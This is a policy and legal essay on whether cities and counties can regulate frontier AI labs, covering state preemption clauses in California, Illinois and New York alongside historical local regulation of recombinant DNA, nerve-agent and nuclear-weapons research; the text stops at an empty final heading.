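# Whether frontier AI development lies beyond the reach of local democratic control

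## What would it mean for AI development to be beyond local reach?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. State laws that single these models out define them as models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A few companies train them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in the field call these companies labs. Most of their work happens in offices and rented data centers, each located in some city, county or township. In the United States, local voters elect the governments of these places. People disagree about whether those voters have any control over what the labs develop. Understanding the dispute requires some knowledge of how a lab makes a model, what the law lets a town do, and what the parties mean by control.

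### How a lab makes a model

Labs train a model by repeatedly trying it on enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Engineers store the weights as files, and anyone with those files and suitable machines can run the model. The machines supply compute, the computing power from chips and electricity that labs need to train and run models.

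Most of the compute spending on AI research and development goes to work that comes before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, say this work includes experiments at various scales, producing synthetic data, testing ideas, and training whole models that the lab never releases. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it eventually released. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of the spending. The estimates are very uncertain, but in all three cases the final runs account for a minority of the total. Developing a model therefore involves many activities that need not happen in one building, and a rule aimed only at the final run would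 miss most of the work.

The final training run needs many chips at once, and the chips need power and land. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware; the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, and the computing halls fill only about a tenth of it. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is about three times as large, by Epoch AI's measurements from satellite images. A campus does not correspond to a single model, however, because operators can run many jobs on one site in parallel or divide it among several users.

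Staff then use the finished model inside the lab to write code and run experiments that go into the next model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market prospectus as showing that this loop, in which AI improves AI, is the core of the company's business plan (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Internal use requires chips and people but no customers, sales or announcement, so a town could host it without knowing.

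Labs usually release a model as a service, keeping the weights on servers they own or rent while customers send requests over the internet. Serving those customers takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and finds that the company split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. A lab can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download it, and the lab doesn't have to supply anything further.

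A frontier lab employs few people relative to its revenue. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the same six months, about four times what it cost to serve customers. Excluding staff equity, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts energy at only 2–7% of the cost of developing the models it examined, and computing hardware at 61–76%.

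The company that applies to a county for a building permit is often not the one that trains the model, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts for computing services and equipment, 70% of which cannot be cancelled. Other estimates based on the filing are $750 billion or more. Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million.

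### Localities, host states and the law between them

A locality is a city, county, town or township with an elected government. A host state is the state, or outside the United States the region, that contains a lab or data center. San Francisco, for example, is a locality, and California is its host state. The federal Constitution has many provisions about the states but none about how they share power with their municipalities, and courts have interpreted this omission to mean that a town has whatever powers its state chooses to give it.

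The older doctrine about that gift is Dillon's rule, named after John F. Dillon, chief justice of Iowa's Supreme Court in the 1860s, who thought city governments unwise, extravagant and prone to favoritism. *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the rule rests on the premise that municipalities owe their existence and all their powers to the legislature. A municipality therefore has only the powers that the legislature expressly granted, those that the express grants necessarily imply, and those indispensable to the municipality's declared purposes. If a court is unsure whether a power exists, it rules against the municipality.

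Under home rule, a locality may instead legislate on its own affairs without specific permission. Home rule can include both initiative, which is the power to act, and immunity, which is protection against being overruled by the state. The early home rule provisions, beginning with Missouri's in 1875, gave cities both, but only over "local" or "municipal" affairs, and judges who still resolved doubts against cities read those words narrowly. California's constitution has a clause of this type. Most home rule states now follow a different model, which the American Municipal Association proposed in 1953. Under this model, a city with full home rule has initiative as wide as the legislature's own but no immunity, so the legislature may override any local law.

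Many states mix the doctrines. Texas lets a city of more than 5,000 people adopt a home rule charter, but it gives its counties no home rule. With narrow exceptions, counties also have no zoning power, meaning they can't decide what may be built where. The council's zoning map in such a city covers sites inside the city limits, but a site a mile outside them may have no zoning at all.

Even under Dillon's rule, localities can have power over AI infrastructure. Virginia follows the rule but has granted its counties the power to zone, which Fairfax County uses to regulate data centers in some detail. According to the American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World*, a developer there needs a discretionary permit for a data center above 40,000 square feet in a commercial district or 80,000 in an industrial one, and may not build within 200 feet of a residential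 district. Most American cities, towns and counties have broad authority of this sort over private land, but they often have less over the energy projects that supply the data centers. Nearly half the states limit local authority over the siting of large solar and wind projects, let developers bypass it, or run a parallel process of their own.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. It is express when a statute forbids localities to regulate a subject, and implied when a court concludes that a local rule conflicts with state law or that the state has taken over the whole subject. *Home Rule Reinforcement* describes the tests for implied preemption as vague enough to leave judges wide discretion. Ohio gave its municipalities home rule in 1912, yet the state can override their minimum wage ordinances, as the textbook chapter *Intergovernmental Relationships*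 notes. Some legislatures have also set penalties for local officials who merely keep a forbidden ordinance on the books. Congress can preempt both state and local law.

### Jurisdiction over a place and over a company

A government with the power to make a rule also needs jurisdiction over the people the rule applies to. Jurisdiction can be based on territory, which covers conduct that happens within the government's borders or has substantial effects there. It can also be based on nationality, which covers the government's own people and companies even when they act abroad.

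Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, applied both ideas to national governments. They collected 775 data center projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. The US government may therefore have a claim to jurisdiction over data centers in other countries, and their operators may have to answer to it as well as to the host country. They add that a claim of jurisdiction does not amount to control, which depends on the power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

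The analogy applies only partly to American localities. A county can rely on little besides its territory, since no company is a "national" of a county. A state has more authority to draw on, because companies incorporate under state law and do business throughout the state. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Delaware corporation with its principal offices on Market Street in San Francisco. According to Epoch AI, the company also uses Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to another lab, SpaceXAI. Delaware law defines Anthropic's duties to its stockholders and to its public purpose, while Memphis has the data center's noise and demand for power. None of these governments has the staff, the chips and the corporate charter all within its jurisdiction.

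### Authority, enforcement and effect

"Reach" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about local control comes from confusing them. It can mean authority, the right to make a rule; enforcement, the power to make people obey it; or effect, the ability to change what labs develop, wherever they do it.

A county board can block a data center without changing the AI model that would have been trained there. The board has the authority to refuse the project if the state has given the county zoning power and has not preempted its use. It can also enforce the refusal, because nobody can put up several hundred acres of buildings and substations in secret, and a court can order a builder to stop. But if the lab that would have rented the campus rents the same number of chips in another state, its researchers can run the same experiments, train on the same data and produce the same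 model, perhaps without ever hearing of the vote. The county would still have avoided the noise and the load on its grid, which may be all its voters wanted.

Two people could agree on every fact about this county, yet one could cite it as proof that local control is real and the other as proof that it is empty. How often votes on data centers end this way is a separate question, and the answer depends on where the refused projects go.

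### The sceptical argument

The case against local control is mainly a case about effect. In premises it runs:

1. Model weights can be copied anywhere, so a place that governs the files within its borders does not govern the model.
2. Labs can relocate, so a place that regulates a lab strictly will lose it.
3. Higher governments control compute, so a locality cannot govern the input that no lab can do without.
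4. Therefore local voters cannot control the development of frontier AI.

The first premise has a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, whoever obtains a model's weights can run it in any jurisdiction that has the machines. In the broad version, other developers can reproduce the model's abilities without copying any files. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could match the result for a fraction of the original cost. Epoch AI judged in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that any frontier capability was likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That supports the broad version, but it does not show that a lab's current weights are easy to obtain.

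A sceptic can support the second premise by pointing to a lab's accounts. A lab that rents its chips has little property of its own to abandon, because much of what it has is people, files and contracts, and the chips may already be in another state. It is less certain that the people would move. A company can change its registered address quickly, but it can relocate its researchers only if they agree to go.

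The third premise rests on the difference in scale between governments. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's compute capacity. The federal government has a territorial claim to all of that capacity, while a county has a claim only to the campus within its borders. The federal government has also begun to use its position through Executive Order 14318, which speeds up federal permits for large data centers and directs agencies to steer money toward AI projects. However, the American Planning Association notes that the order does not override local zoning.

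Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a government can influence development solely through weights, labs and compute, and if "control" means affecting the technology everywhere, a standard that many national governments would also fail.

Those who reject the conclusion point to other facts. Labs cluster geographically. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reports that AI firms account for 46% of American demand for tech offices, and that one San Francisco district holds a quarter of that. A data center cannot move to another county once it is built. Cities and counties can tax and license businesses of any kind, within the limits of state law. A state that hosts labs can also regulate them directly, as California did with SB 53, its statute on frontier AI developers.

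## May a city or county regulate an AI lab?

California's SB 53 gave the state authority over frontier labs and took some away from cities and counties. A California city may still regulate a lab in most of the ways it regulates any other local business, but it may not write its own rules on how the lab handles its models' most serious dangers. Illinois cities will lose a wider power on January 1, 2027, when that state's SB 315 takes effect. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not mention local law.

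### The California clause

California's constitution lets counties and cities make and enforce local ordinances that don't conflict with the state's general laws. Section 5(f) of SB 53 creates such a conflict by preempting some local AI laws. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it preempts any "rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law" that a city, county or other local body adopts on or after January 1, 2025, if that law "specifically" concerns regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

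The clause overrides an ordinance only if the ordinance fits every part of its description. Frontier developers are those who have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. The word "specifically" in the clause matters because many local laws affect labs without being about them, but the law firm O'Melveny omits it from its summary. Section 5(c) also preserves the duties that companies owe under other laws.

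The words "city and county" cover San Francisco, the only place in California that is both. The cutoff date is almost nine months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, so a city could not have saved an ordinance by passing it while the bill was pending. San Francisco's voters can't avoid the clause by initiative either, because an initiative can enact only what the city itself has the power to enact.

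Legislators added the clause preempting local regulation of frontier models after the Assembly's privacy committee had already passed the bill 10–0. It was one of several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the committee's second hearing on September 11, 2025, lists 13 of these changes. Others removed the independent audits that labs would have needed from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly last amended the text on September 5 and sent it back to committee on September 8, so members and the public had less than a week with the final version before the hearing.

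There is no public record of who wanted the clause. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups jointly asked for amendments, and the parts of their letter that the committee reprinted concern company size, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. The Business Software Alliance's letter of opposition, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), does not mention cities or counties. No city, county or association of local governments appears on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. Local governments may have had no plans to regulate labs, or may not have noticed the clause in time.

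### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, takes more power from local governments. Section 35, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Enrolled*, makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State." It relies on Article VII, section 6(h) of the Illinois constitution, which lets the legislature reserve to the state almost any home rule power except the power to tax.

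Section 35 has no cutoff date and is not limited to catastrophic risk. It would override a Chicago ordinance requiring labs to test their frontier models for racial bias, whereas the same ordinance in San Francisco would probably survive SB 53. But the Illinois clause covers only frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as a ban on local regulation of AI in general (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the drafting history supports the narrower reading. A version that the Illinois General Assembly considered in May 2026 included a sentence that would also have stopped home rule cities and counties from regulating the disclosure of AI use in commercial messages to consumers. The Assembly's later *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* deleted that sentence.

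The home rule clause seems to have been added late in Illinois too. On May 13, McCoy (2026) warned Illinois counties in *The County Lens* about two other AI bills that would limit home rule, one on chatbot disclosures and one on consumer data. McCoy described SB 315 at length in the same article without mentioning such a limit, but the clause was in the bill within a week.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not address local preemption, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The state constitution lets localities pass laws for the safety, health and well-being of people within them, provided those laws are not inconsistent with the state's general laws. New York City could therefore adopt a safety ordinance for AI labs, and a lab that objected would have to persuade a judge that the state had implicitly preempted it.

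The lab could argue that the RAISE Act leaves no room for local rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the act creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services, lets that office write further reporting rules and leaves most penalties to the attorney general. A judge could take so complete a scheme as a sign that the legislature wanted to reserve the whole subject for the state. The city could reply that legislators had California's statute in front of them and borrowed much of its language, but chose to leave out section 5(f). The city would find it easier to defend a rule that required extra paperwork than one that forbade a training run the state allows.

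New York's courts have read even an express preemption clause narrowly. In 2014 the state's highest court let the town of Dryden keep out fracking by zoning, although a state statute displaced local laws on the regulation of oil and gas drilling. The judges distinguished regulating how an industry operates from deciding where it may operate. On that reasoning, a New York town could decide where a lab may put its buildings even if the legislature later added a preemption clause to the RAISE Act.

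Outside these three states, a city's power over labs depends on the ordinary law of home rule and Dillon's rule, with some new exceptions. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 sets a very high legal standard for any local attempt to regulate AI, including through fees and conditions. A Montana city might have to defend even a fire rule for server rooms that a California city could pass without difficulty. Legislators in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia were considering similar bills in the spring of 2026, according to Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026). The bills appear to follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for states to copy.

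### Five imagined ordinances in San Francisco

San Francisco is the natural place to test the California clause because Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered there. None of the five ordinances below exists in the form described.

**A safety license for training runs.** Suppose San Francisco's Board of Supervisors forbids any company to start a frontier training run from an office in the city until a city inspector has approved its precautions against catastrophe. SB 53 bars this because the ordinance is new, singles out frontier developers, and concerns the risk that the clause names.

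San Francisco is a charter city, so it could argue that the license is a municipal affair, on which its own law prevails over state law. Courts would be very unlikely to treat a biological weapon or a billion-dollar cyberattack as a municipal affair. SB 53 lacks the formal finding of statewide concern that California's legislature often adds when it means to bind charter cities, but courts decide for themselves whether a matter is municipal.

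The supervisors might do better if the license covered a different subject, such as chatbots that encourage users to commit suicide. That harm falls outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which begins at more than 50 casualties. A lab would then have to argue that the state had implicitly taken over all regulation of frontier AI. That is hard to believe because section 5(f) is worded narrowly, and the legislature could have claimed the whole subject, as Illinois later did. The license might still fail for other reasons, including a conflict with California's other AI statutes or with the First Amendment.

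**A fire and building code for server rooms** would survive a legal challenge, because rules on backup batteries, sprinklers and electrical loads concern fire and apply to a bank's server room as much as to a lab's. The main limit is California's building law, which lets a locality tighten the state's standards only where local climate, geology or topography makes the change reasonably necessary. San Francisco can cite its earthquakes. A "fire code" that capped the number of chips at a frontier lab to keep its models small would in effect be a safety license, and a court would probably treat it as one. Even a genuine fire code would have little effect on frontier training, because the labs rent most of their chips in other places.

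A **general business license** survives even more easily. San Francisco already requires nearly every business to register each year, and that requirement predates 2025 and applies regardless of what the business does. The city could refuse a license to a lab that failed to register or pay its fees, as it could with a restaurant, but it could not make renewal depend on the quality of the lab's plan for catastrophic risk.

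A duty to disclose local electricity use survives if it falls on every large user, and San Francisco already requires owners of larger commercial buildings to report their energy use. A duty on frontier labs alone is less certain to survive because it would single them out, though it would not dictate how they manage catastrophic risk. Much could depend on the supervisors' stated reasons. If they said the city needed the data to plan its grid, the ordinance should stand. If they said the city wanted to detect dangerous training runs, a court would have to decide whether section 5(f) concerns only what a local law requires or also why the city passed it. The city has the better argument on the text. Even if the ordinance stood, the city would learn less than it hoped, since meters in San Francisco do not measure a training run in Indiana or Texas.

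Suppose San Francisco passed an ordinance allowing the city to buy AI services only from labs that pay an independent auditor to check their precautions against catastrophic risk. The ordinance would name frontier developers and concern catastrophic risk, so its validity would depend on whether a customer's terms count as regulation, which a court would have to decide.

San Francisco would argue that it is spending its own money and that labs can sell to someone else if they dislike the terms. California's courts have some sympathy for charter cities in this position. In 2012 the state supreme court held that the city of Vista did not have to require state-set wages on building projects it funded itself.

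A lab would answer with *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986). Wisconsin had refused to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, and the US Supreme Court held that the state was punishing conduct, not just choosing suppliers. The case concerned federal preemption, so it does not control the meaning of SB 53, but a California judge could borrow the distinction. The city is acting like a careful buyer if it asks for test results on the model its staff will use, but it looks more like a regulator if it demands audits of every model the lab trains, including those the city will never buy.

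*Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Illinois association of counties (ISACo), suggests that counties use the new law as a reference point for their own purchasing standards, and ask how vendors document risks and whether their tools undergo independent review. The association did not complain there about the loss of home rule power. A large city's contracts matter somewhat to a lab, but few labs would change how they train a model to keep such a contract.

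San Francisco can also enforce some state laws. California's unfair competition statute lets the city attorney sue businesses over unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2024 the city attorney used it against websites that generate fake nude images of real people. A lab that deceived its customers could face a similar suit. It is less clear whether a breach of SB 53 itself could support one, because only the attorney general can sue for that act's penalties. The city's business taxes and its zoning, wage, noise and health rules apply to a lab as they do to any other employer.

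### The dispute over a single state rule

Industry argues for consistent rules across jurisdictions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted a letter in which Anthropic supported SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. The Business Software Alliance opposed the bill and also preferred a single national law. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that industry lobbyists urged Illinois legislators to follow the model of New York and California. None of them was talking about cities, but the argument applies more strongly to local rules because California has 58 counties and more than 480 cities. A lab that had to file a different safety plan in each would spend a great deal on lawyers for little improvement in safety.

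That picture is rather unlikely, however, because few cities contain a frontier lab and few of the others would bother to write rules for one. The legislature could also have dealt with contradictory duties by voiding only those local rules that a lab could not obey without breaking the state's. It did something similar for federal law. SB 53 lets a lab meet its duty to report incidents by following a designated federal standard that is equivalent or stricter, but it doesn't let a lab do the same with a stricter city rule.

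The argument from expertise is closest to Newsom's. When he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he said that any California approach had to rest on evidence and science. He then commissioned a report from a group led by three prominent academics, and SB 53 draws on that report. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) praises "state-level oversight" and warns against duplicative or conflicting requirements, although the warning concerns state and federal rules. Few cities employ anyone who could judge whether a lab's test for bioweapon risk is any good. San Francisco could hire such people more easily than most places, but it would be competing with the labs for them.

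Oversight also costs money. The California Legislature's floor analysis of *SB 53* (2025) estimates that the bill would cost the state's Office of Emergency Services in the low millions of dollars a year, with hundreds of thousands more for the Department of Technology and an uncertain sum for the attorney general's lawyers. San Francisco could afford that, unlike a rural county. But taxpayers need not bear the cost. Illinois charges large labs for the administration of its act, and a city with the legal power to regulate could try to do the same. The expense is therefore a better reason for a small county not to regulate than for a state to forbid every city from regulating.

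Defenders of local power respond by appealing to accountability. Hung (2026), writing about a Portland law, worries about preemption that goes beyond displacing conflicting rules and leaves no room for any local voice, as a ten-year federal ban proposed in 2025 would have done. The Local Solutions Support Center, which helps localities resist preemption and compiled the list of bills that Route Fifty reported, holds a similar view.

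SB 53 gives some support to the view that frontier AI development lies beyond local democratic control. If the attorney general decides not to sue a lab, San Francisco cannot sue for the act's penalties instead. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute does not list local governments as recipients, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. A lab must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, and that authority may be a local police or fire department. San Francisco's supervisors would have no similar right to be told about a danger that was serious but not imminent.

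The objection to city regulation is that a catastrophe would also harm people outside the city. San Francisco has about 2% of California's people, and the other 98% have as much reason to want a say over a model that could help someone build a weapon. This is a good argument for letting the state set minimum requirements, but a weaker one for stopping a city from setting stricter rules for the labs inside its borders, unless those rules would drive the labs away or make them less safe.

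Defenders of local power also value experiment, and the history of SB 53 supports their case. The amendments that removed independent audits from the bill also barred California cities from requiring them. Business groups had made the serious objection that there were too few competent auditors and agreed standards. A single city could have tested that objection with little burden on everyone else. Instead, Illinois, which SB 53 does not bind, will test it on the whole industry by requiring annual audits from 2028.

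## Have cities controlled laboratory research before?

At least one American city has licensed research for decades. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed safety rules for a new technique in biology, and it still enforces a version of them. In 1984 the city banned Defense Department-funded work on nerve agents, and the state's highest court upheld the ban. Oakland, California, tried to keep out nuclear weapons work but lost in federal court.

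### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often so that a bacterium will carry and copy a foreign gene. In 1974 many molecular biologists agreed to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments because they could not rule out creating a dangerous microbe. They met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to work out precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, issued guidelines based largely on that meeting. The guidelines defined levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1, the loosest, to P4, the strictest, and assigned a level to each kind of experiment. They applied only to researchers who received NIH money.

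Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the university announced the required public meeting in a newspaper's classified advertisements without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and scientists who shared their worries invited a member of the city council to watch a university committee review it. A newspaper story then reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a populist who had feuded with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard.

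The council held hearings on June 23 and July 7, 1976. Vellucci asked whether the work would be safer in an unpopulated part of the country, and what the laboratories would pour into the sewers. State law gave cities broad power over threats to public health, so the council could act once he had made the research a health matter. *Current Opinion*, by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists critical of the research, records a 5–4 vote for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, and then by another 30 days in January 1977, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* and *DNA Eventually*.

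The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Writing for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of experts because the dispute was among scientists and few people who knew the subject were undecided. He chose residents instead, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. The board could hire consultants, question the universities' own safety committees and ask for the laboratory plans.

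Its members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day (2026). They recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions. Harvard biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who did not, both praised the members' work.

On February 7, 1977, the council adopted the recommendations by 9 votes to 0. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even Vellucci voted in favor. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required everyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for the work. Laboratories also had to train their staff, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect escaped organisms in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.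 A new city committee reviewed every proposal and visited the laboratories. The city banned the most hazardous class of experiments. It could fine a violator $200 a day or close the facility.

In December 1976 David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, warned that researchers would leave, but *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus* (1976) found only one at Harvard whom the moratorium had directly affected. That researcher, Tom Maniatis, took his work to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and, according to Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis*, never moved into his Harvard laboratory. After the ordinance passed, Baltimore complained that it forbade experiments the NIH allowed. Cambridge enforced its rules, but determined scientists could do the forbidden experiments elsewhere. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert did some of his gene cloning at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

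### The companies that came afterwards

By 1979 the city's committee had lost too many members to function legally, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 one. The repeal was discovered in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology company that Gilbert had helped to found, asked about opening a laboratory in Cambridge. A private company without federal grants did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, so without a city ordinance nobody would have regulated its work.

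Biogen helped the city write a new ordinance. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to a yearly review of its permit, because the city could then shut an expensive plant at any renewal. The council settled on a yearly inspection instead and passed the ordinance in April 1981 by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci against. An amendment made companies share the cost of the enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Two years later, Vellucci attended the opening of Biogen's new plant and joked about the company's tax payments.

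The City of Cambridge's current *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) would keep the NIH guidelines in force in Cambridge even if the NIH abolished them. Cambridge Day reports that about 130 biotechnology companies now hold city permits. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) reports that residents feel protected and that their recent disputes with laboratories have been about nuisance and housing, though the department helps run the system it is judging. Recombinant DNA has caused no public health crisis in Cambridge or anywhere else, which is reassuring about the technique but makes it impossible to tell whether the city's rules prevented anything.

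Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the ordinance also produced an unexpectedly business-friendly environment and anchored biotechnology in Cambridge. Scheffler's explanation is that laboratories are expensive and hard to convert to other uses, so lenders feared that public opposition would stop a project halfway, and a permit under settled rules reduced that fear. Biogen's managers wrote in internal documents that in Cambridge the battle had already been fought. The Genetics Institute, another early company, first tried neighboring Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents turned out to question the plan, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the company gave up the site. It opened a laboratory in Boston but met similar resistance there, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

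The same documents show that Biogen had other reasons to choose Cambridge. Its American advisers believed the laboratory had to be near MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. The city also had David Clem, who rented to young companies that other landlords avoided and, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023), became the largest developer of biotechnology buildings east of the Mississippi. A state cap on property taxes in 1980 gave city officials a new reason to welcome business. Across the country, Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to escape demands for regulation, and the industry grew around San Francisco Bay as well. The industry's growth in Cambridge after regulation therefore does not show that regulation caused it. But the Cambridge record does refute the prediction that strict local rules must drive a research industry away, and it suggests that companies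 may mind uncertainty more than strictness.

### Nerve agents in Cambridge

In March 1984 the health commissioner of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the testing, storage, transport and disposal of five chemical warfare agents, including sarin, VX and mustard. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, had been testing small quantities of such agents there under contracts with the Defense Department. Its laboratory met every applicable federal and state standard but stood within several hundred feet of homes and shops. A scientific advisory committee later judged a release "unlikely but not impossible" and the risk unacceptable in such a crowded city. The firm sued, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ban in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. v. Commissioner of Health & Hospitals* (1985).

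The firm mainly argued that a city cannot interfere with national defense. The judges replied that Cambridge was not uniquely suited to this research and that the Defense Department could do it elsewhere. The firm warned that other cities would copy the ban until the department had nowhere left to do the research. The judges found this too hypothetical, since only one other city had considered the matter and the department could use its own bases.

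No federal statute prevented the city from acting, either. Congress had regulated parts of the military's chemical weapons program, but it had not required or encouraged private companies to do such research, and it had not reserved the whole subject for federal regulation. The firm could not obey both the city and its federal contracts, but the judges held that a contract with the federal government is not federal law. Otherwise, the Defense Department could have exempted its contractors from local safety rules simply by signing contracts with them.

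The court required little proof from the city. A challenger had to show that there was no conceivable ground for the regulation, and a risk that experts called unlikely was enough to uphold it. Justice Lynch dissented on this point. He noted that the commissioner had ordered the ban before the studies were complete, that neither study had estimated the chance of an accident except in general terms, and that the firm had spent about $1 million on the laboratory with the city's knowledge and approval. His objection would apply even more strongly to a local rule about AI catastrophe, for which nobody has accident statistics, but a city would not need such statistics under the majority's test.

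### Nuclear weapons in Oakland

By the end of the 1980s, more than 160 American cities and counties had declared themselves nuclear-free zones. Most declarations were symbolic, but Nevins explains in *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* (1990) that Oakland's was not. In November 1988, 57% of the city's voters approved Measure T, which prohibited the production of nuclear weapons and the operation of reactors in Oakland, regulated the transport of radioactive materials, and barred most city contracts with weapons makers. The measure covered federal agencies as well as companies, and nuclear materials from the surrounding naval bases regularly passed through the city's streets. The Justice Department sued in 1989, the first time it had challenged such a zone.

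In *United States v. City of Oakland* (1990), a federal district judge struck down nearly all of the measure, leaving only minor provisions such as the road signs at the city limits. The judge held that it intruded on the federal government's war powers and conflicted with both the Atomic Energy Act, by which Congress took over the regulation of nuclear safety, and federal law on the transport of hazardous materials. The judge distinguished *Arthur D. Little*, which concerned a fairly narrow health rule, on the ground that Oakland had expressed general disapproval of nuclear weapons and meant to change national policy. The city did not appeal, but Oakland Wiki's *Measure T* records that the council reaffirmed the measure in 1992 as far as the law allowed.

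Together, the two decisions suggest a rule. A city may forbid a dangerous activity within its limits to protect its residents, even if the federal government is paying for it, as long as the activity can go on elsewhere and Congress has not reserved the subject. It may not use its local powers to obstruct or redirect national policy. Neither decision binds most of the country, because one came from a state court and the other from a federal trial court. The line between protecting residents and obstructing national policy is also less clear than the Oakland judge made it look. Measure T contained findings about residents' health too, and Nevins argues that a court following the Massachusetts reasoning might have upheld it.

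A city's power to restrict an AI lab could therefore depend largely on how it wrote the ordinance. A ban on a hazardous procedure in a particular kind of building would resemble the Cambridge regulation, while a ban on frontier training that opened by condemning the race to build ever more capable AI would resemble Measure T, at least if the federal government had made that race its policy. A California city would first have to overcome the state's bar on local rules about catastrophic risk.

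### What carries over to AI

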